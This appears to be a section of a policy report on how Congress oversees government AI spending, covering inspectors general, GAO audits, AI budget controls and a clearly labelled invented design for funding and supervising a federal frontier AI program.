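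Diplomats could be as unhelpful as the Pentagon. In 2013 the deputy US ambassador in Kabul told a Justice Department official working with the inspector general's office to drop an investigation of President Hamid Karzai's brother and the first vice president. Both had links to a fraud of nearly $1 billion that almost brought down Afghanistan's largest bank. Inspectors general can report independently, but they can't make prosecutors bring a case.

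A 2024 law closed the office on January 31, 2026, and its website went offline. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the military academy at West Point, posted a copy of the final report to preserve it.

Presidents have also resisted the model directly. In March 2020 Congress created a special inspector general for pandemic lending and required the office to tell Congress if an agency refused it information. When President Trump signed the law, he wrote that he would not interpret this provision as allowing the inspector general to report to Congress without presidential supervision. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate them.

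### Auditors and secret spending

GAO has trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. It gave up auditing the Central Intelligence Agency in 1962 because the agency would not show it enough information. In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The resulting directive calls for general cooperation but shields core subjects, including collection operations, analysis and intelligence funding. The limit on funding information would obstruct an audit of what the agencies spend on AI. In Britain, by contrast, the National Audit Office audits the accounts of the three intelligence agencies, and Parliament receives a combined statement.

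Published totals are a much cruder check. In 1994 the amounts the law authorized were secret, and in public debate House members could say only that the bill was about 2% below the previous year's. Since the 2007 disclosure law, anyone can see larger changes, such as the main intelligence program's fall from $53.9 billion in fiscal 2012 to $49.0 billion in 2013, when automatic budget cuts took effect. The totals can at least show whether spy agencies shared in a general cut. The law lets the president waive publication on national security grounds, but no president has done this so far.

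GAO has better access at the Pentagon, where the bigger difficulty is time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) responded to a request in a 2020 House committee report. A 2024 Senate committee report asked for a review of the Pentagon's rules for using AI responsibly, and GAO published that review on October 14, 2026. In between, the department moved its chief AI officer one level further from the secretary and adopted a strategy that stressed speed. A report that takes two years will usually describe AI systems that the department has already replaced.

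### Controls on AI money for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress has attached many duties to the Pentagon's AI work, but few conditions that withhold money. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 ordered the department to keep DeepSeek's Chinese models off its systems and to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI, which must report by January 31, 2027. On the civilian side, the main control was a $10 million limit on funding for NIST's AI testing center, set in the explanatory statement.

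For fiscal 2027, the House committee's bill would make the Pentagon rewrite its policy on autonomous and AI systems, with requirements for testing, human involvement and records that auditors can check. It would also create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The program would give members a regular account of what went wrong, which they now lack, but the Democrats' summary mentions no money that depends on the program. The clearest fence on AI money is still the one in the Senate bill, which applies to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

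Congress seems to have weakened one proposed control while drafting it. Members had worried that the Pentagon's research chief could not stop the military services from spending on prototypes that nobody would use, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that committees were considering a certification process for research budgets. The House Armed Services Committee then drafted a section headed "Budget Review and Certification". The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as printed on December 8, changes the heading to "Budget review and guidance". A power to certify a budget usually includes the power to refuse, so the change of wording probably matters.

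The House spending bill would instead let Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department without consulting Congress, on the assumption that AI tools will save that much, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Their summary is partisan, and departments often receive general savings targets. Still, the clause would allow cuts to other programs based on an untested claim about AI.

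Late paperwork also weakens the ordinary controls. The Senate Appropriations Committee saw a "modest improvement" in how quickly the administration sent budget details for fiscal 2027, and added reporting requirements to get them sooner. It also complained that requests for multiyear contracts had arrived as corrections months after the budget, although long-standing law sets out how to make them.

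### What the Pentagon spends on AI

The Pentagon cannot yet give Congress a dependable total for its AI spending. In 2022, GAO found that the department's inventory of AI work left out classified activities, and that the department had no full plan for completing the inventory or collecting the related budget data. GAO recommended such a plan, and later marked the recommendation as carried out because the Pentagon had supplied a roadmap in response to a White House request. But the roadmap is a schedule for producing the figures, and GAO's update reports no total.

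The Pentagon reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026, according to GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2021 it had counted 685 AI "projects". The Pentagon's AI work has certainly not shrunk by almost half since then, so the two counts must measure different things, and neither measures spending.

Budget requests show what the administration wanted for named programs such as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but not how much AI the services buy inside ordinary weapons and software contracts. Officials at the Pentagon and four other agencies told GAO that AI's pricing and overall cost were a problem when buying it. Exact figures of any kind are hard to get because the Pentagon has not passed an audit, although it accounts for almost half of the government's discretionary spending, as GAO testified in 2026.

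Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance on which of its parts is responsible for what in AI. The department accepted the recommendation, but the guidance is now due in April 2027. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations like this one.

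## A worked design for a government frontier AI program

The Pentagon spreads its AI spending over so many budget lines that nobody can yet total it. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress instead fund one large project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. All 12 commissioners approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which listed this proposal first.

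The panel asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, so that manufacturers would fill those orders first. The recommendation includes no test that a model has to pass, no report to Congress and no point at which funding ends. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the panel gave no specific investment strategies either. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run on contracts with AI companies, and that the panel had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

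Others took up the idea. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) called for "moonshot" programs and new funding mechanisms. An article in Lawfare argued that the Apollo program was a better model than the Manhattan Project because it was broader. The choice of model also matters for oversight, since NASA publicly asked Congress for Apollo's funding every year.

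Two later proposals address how to control such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should build AGI, but proposes that Congress create a board with legal power to approve or block large training runs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls for checks "in place from the very beginning" and a way to halt development. It also predicts that the government will pay for most research on controlling very capable systems, because companies have little commercial reason to do it.

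The real program closest to this design is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, without a defined budget, to speed up science with AI. More than 15 agencies are backing it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the money for it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

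Pooling agencies' money gets a program started quickly, but each appropriations subcommittee sees only its own agencies' share. According to the Institute for Progress, the Department of Energy's early awards came mostly from annual appropriations and partly from the 2025 reconciliation law. The department has requested $1.2 billion for its AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and appropriators can raise or cut that amount. But the department-wide totals in its *Budget in Brief* leave out $5.424 billion of reconciliation money.

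### An invented program under five kinds of funding

The program in the rest of this section and its yearly figures are invented. A department wants $5 billion over five years: $3.5 billion for a computing cluster, including its chips and power supply, $1 billion for building models, and $0.5 billion for safety evaluation. It commits $2.0 billion to the cluster in the first year, $1.0 billion in the second and $0.5 billion in the third. Each year it also commits $200 million to models and $100 million to evaluation. Total commitments for the five years are $2.3 billion, $1.3 billion, $0.8 billion, $0.3 billion and $0.3 billion.

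Under annual funding, Congress provides the money for each year's commitments in that year's bill. The classified version follows the same schedule but puts the money in a military account. Emergency funding comes in two bills, one for the first two years and one for the rest, while reconciliation provides all the money at once. In the loan version, the government lends a company $3.5 billion to build the cluster, and Congress appropriates $350 million for expected losses, based on the 10% loss rate that the Pentagon's loan office now estimates. Annual bills pay for the models and the evaluation, because safety tests earn no revenue to repay a loan.

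| | Annual | Emergency | Reconciliation | Classified | Loan for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the amount? | Appropriators, both chambers, president | The same, and the president must also designate the money | Authorizing committees and a simple majority | Cleared committees; few others know the sum | Congress approves the expected loss; officials choose the borrower |
| How tightly does the law fix the purpose? | Broad account, with detailed tables | Often one broad line | Binding amounts, usually without tables | Secret table with legal force | Mostly through the loan contract |
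| How long does the money last? | One or two years | Until the next bill | Five years | One or two years | Decades, until repayment |
| What must the agency tell Congress? | Full public justification | A short request | Little, unless tied to the money | Full justification, for cleared readers | Cost estimates and an annual report |
| What can anyone do about misuse? | Cut next year's money | Refuse the next bill | Pass a new law | Cut next year's money, without public debate | Enforce the contract |

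The next table shows, in billions of dollars, how much of the program's money still depends on a new law at the end of each year. Critics can hold that money back by not voting for it, but cancelling money already provided takes a new law.

| Funding | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Emergency, two bills | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
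| Reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classified | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loan for the cluster | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixed design, described below | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The figures are the same under annual and classified funding, but a senator who wanted to cut the classified program would have to persuade colleagues without saying publicly what it did. From the first day, reconciliation would leave Congress with no money to withhold, even though $2.7 billion would still be uncommitted a year later.

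Under the loan, the company has to earn the money back, most likely by charging the program for computing time. Repaying $3.5 billion over ten years takes $350 million a year before interest, more than the program's whole annual budget for models. The loan looks cheapest because members vote on $1.85 billion instead of $5 billion, but Congress would have to fund those charges later, after the department had come to depend on the cluster.

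Even the annual figures overstate Congress's power. Of the $2.7 billion outstanding after the first year, $1.5 billion would finish a cluster that the government had already more than half paid for, so members could realistically refuse only the other $1.2 billion.

### A mixed design

The three parts of the program need different defaults for when Congress fails to act. Funding for the cluster should continue, because an unfinished cluster wastes money. Large training runs should stop unless somebody decides to continue them, and safety evaluation should continue regardless. This principle is an inference, since no legislature has funded an AI program this way, but some of the mechanisms for applying it have been used before.

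Congress would provide all $3.5 billion for the cluster in the first annual bill, in a separate account, with five years to spend it. This lets members see the whole price at the start, but the evidence for full funding comes from buildings and ships. Chips go out of date much faster, so the department should probably put up the building first and order some of the chips later from the same account.

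Congress would appropriate the $1 billion for models in annual bills of $200 million. Of that, $50 million would pay for staff and small experiments, and the other $150 million would be fenced off until the board had approved the next large run and sent Congress an evaluation report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling the board's appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five expert members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding.

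Her board would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. It would vote by supermajority. A congressional committee could not hold this veto, because the Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling took away the legal force of committee approval.

Funding fences have been fairly good at producing reports but poor at stopping programs, as with the border technology program SBInet. The board is meant to fix that, because the money would depend on its approval, not just on a report. It is uncertain whether the board would refuse a popular project, and the president might dismiss members who did (Trump dismissed a nuclear regulator in 2025). If the board fails, the yearly vote on the money for models is the fallback.

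Congress would give evaluation its whole $500 million at the start, with no expiry date, in a separate account under a different department. This part has the firmest legal basis, because moving money between accounts takes a statute. Congress would also let the model builders commit training money only in a year when the budget office had released at least $100 million to the evaluators, a condition like the one on drug companies' fees. This condition, which nobody has tried with AI, would apply whether Congress cut the evaluators' money or the president withheld it.

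That sum is about nine times the current budget of CAISI, the US testing center, but it is plausible. A draft House bill of 2026 would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Under the mixed design, Congress can withhold $0.8 billion after the first year, compared with $2.7 billion under annual funding. Most of the difference is the $1.5 billion for the half-built cluster, which members would be reluctant to refuse anyway. The remaining $0.4 billion is evaluation money, which the design deliberately prevents Congress from withholding.

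The government would publish the amount for each of the three parts, the number of large training runs and the board's votes. A classified annex would hold the details of weapons tests and security weaknesses. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) joint report on Chinese AI models also paired public findings with a classified annex. No president has used the legal waiver that would keep the main intelligence budget total secret, which suggests that publishing totals does little harm. That evidence concerns a single total, so publishing three amounts goes a little beyond it.

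The law would give GAO and a special inspector general access from the first contract, and every supplier would have to let them see the program's logs and question its researchers. Congress created its inspector general for Afghan reconstruction six years after funding began, so there is a strong case for starting early. It is less clear that auditors could judge what they saw. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general has the technical depth, and therefore suggests a specialized office. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports from its interviews that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear, so overseers should talk to the researchers directly.

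Someone in Congress would also need to read the reports. The program would fall under the committees on energy, defense, commerce and intelligence, and each might assume that another was overseeing it. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a single committee drawn from both chambers, with the dangers of automated AI research in mind. Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) instead calls for a bipartisan commission with public and private members, and for some immediate steps, such as embedding independent reviewers. A joint committee would fit this design better because its members could also vote on the program's funding. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to promote the industry it oversaw, so the appropriations committees should keep holding their own hearings.

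### Objections to the design

Rivals might move faster than a program that has to wait for its evaluators. Waiting for the board's approval would delay large runs, but the delay would be shorter than the tests if the team prepared the next run while evaluators examined the last model. Quick approval of money also doesn't guarantee quick work. The Pentagon, for example, was slow to use its 2025 reconciliation money.

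In September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to slow down, and it suspended the training of its strongest models (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those pledges do not bind anyone in China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best, and it recommends building an American alternative. It also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, part of any lead the program gained by skipping tests would soon pass to China.

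Speed also carries a diplomatic risk. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a US national project would probably alarm other countries, though it could also make a later slowdown easier by leaving fewer developers to coordinate. The paper also suggests that the project could switch to designing technology to enforce a halt. Under the mixed design, the program could make that change if Congress stopped the training runs, because the cluster and the evaluators would keep their funding.

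A second worry, that publishing anything helps an adversary, is stronger for what the program learns than for what it spends. A $3.5 billion data center is hard to hide because its buildings and power lines show up in satellite pictures, and publishing its price reveals little more. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that checks take time and that officials must hold some information closely, which is the purpose of the classified annex.

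The choice of who runs the program could also make it secret. Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If Clayton's office ran an AI project, its money would probably go into the intelligence budget without any debate about whether it belonged there. The founding law should therefore name the department that runs the program and the accounts that fund it.

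Stopgap budgets are a more ordinary problem. Most of them forbid new programs, so if Congress missed its deadline in the first year, the department could not start without a special exception. Later years are easier to protect because the model money is the same $200 million every year. A stopgap at last year's rate would provide the right amount and normally carry the fence forward too. Under the plain annual schedule, the amounts swing from $2.3 billion to $0.3 billion, so last year's rate would be wrong every year until the fifth. The one-time cluster money should sit in its own account so that appropriators can easily leave it out of a stopgap.

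The design is weakest against a majority that wants the models but not the safety work. Because training money depends on evaluation money, such a majority could not quietly cut the evaluators' funding. It could still repeal that condition in the bill that funded the next training run, if the president agreed. An administration could also release the $100 million and appoint nobody to spend it, much as the Pentagon left most posts in its office for responsible AI empty. The law could require evaluation reports as well as spending, but a department determined to avoid the work can produce thin reports. At most, budget rules can force the majority to weaken the safety work openly.

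### Control over a model that already exists

All of these controls act on money the program still needs, and an AI program needs most of its money early. On the annual schedule, the invented department would have committed 88% of the $5 billion by the end of the third year. If Congress then refused further training money under the mixed design, it would save $400 million and prevent new runs, but the department would keep every model it had already trained.

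A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights, that the department can copy at almost no cost and run on part of a cluster it already owns. Congress could end the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off the money because a bombing campaign needs fuel, crews and munitions every month, whereas a finished model needs only electricity and a few staff. Heavy use costs more because thousands of copies working all day occupy a lot of chips, so a budget limit could hold down the scale of use. But it would do little to stop a small team from using one model for surveillance or a cyberattack.

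Congress can forbid a use outright with an "any funds" clause, as it can for free software. The clause should also cover money appropriated by other laws, or another agency could run the model from its own budget. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation, and a use that costs almost nothing barely shows up in the accounts.

The founding law would therefore need rules on use as well as on money. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints for each model: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before it gains access to new systems or data. The fence can enforce only the first, because the department will have spent the money by the other three. For those, the board needs direct legal authority over the model. The law should also state who may hold copies of the weights, require notice to Congress of each new kind of use, and settle what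 happens to the models when the program ends. It would also have to set how many people must independently approve a major decision, a question raised in *America's Superintelligence Project*.

These rules are harder to enforce because only a few companies can train frontier models. A threat to cancel a contract and hire someone else is therefore weak, and the company that builds the government's model may also be one whose products the evaluators test. A supplier's own decisions could stop the program too. If the invented department had hired OpenAI, the company's September pause might have halted the department's work without a vote in Congress. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted would help the program get scarce chips but would not ease the shortage of developers. Because the rating itself costs nothing, appropriators would not see it in a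 funding request.

If a company owns the finished model, a ban on using public funds does not restrict how the company uses the model with its own money. Congress could regulate those uses by general law, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The contract is a more realistic place for such rules. It could give the government its own copy of the weights, give auditors access for as long as anyone uses the model, and require the company to follow the board's limits in its private business. The company would be most likely to accept those terms before it receives the first payment.
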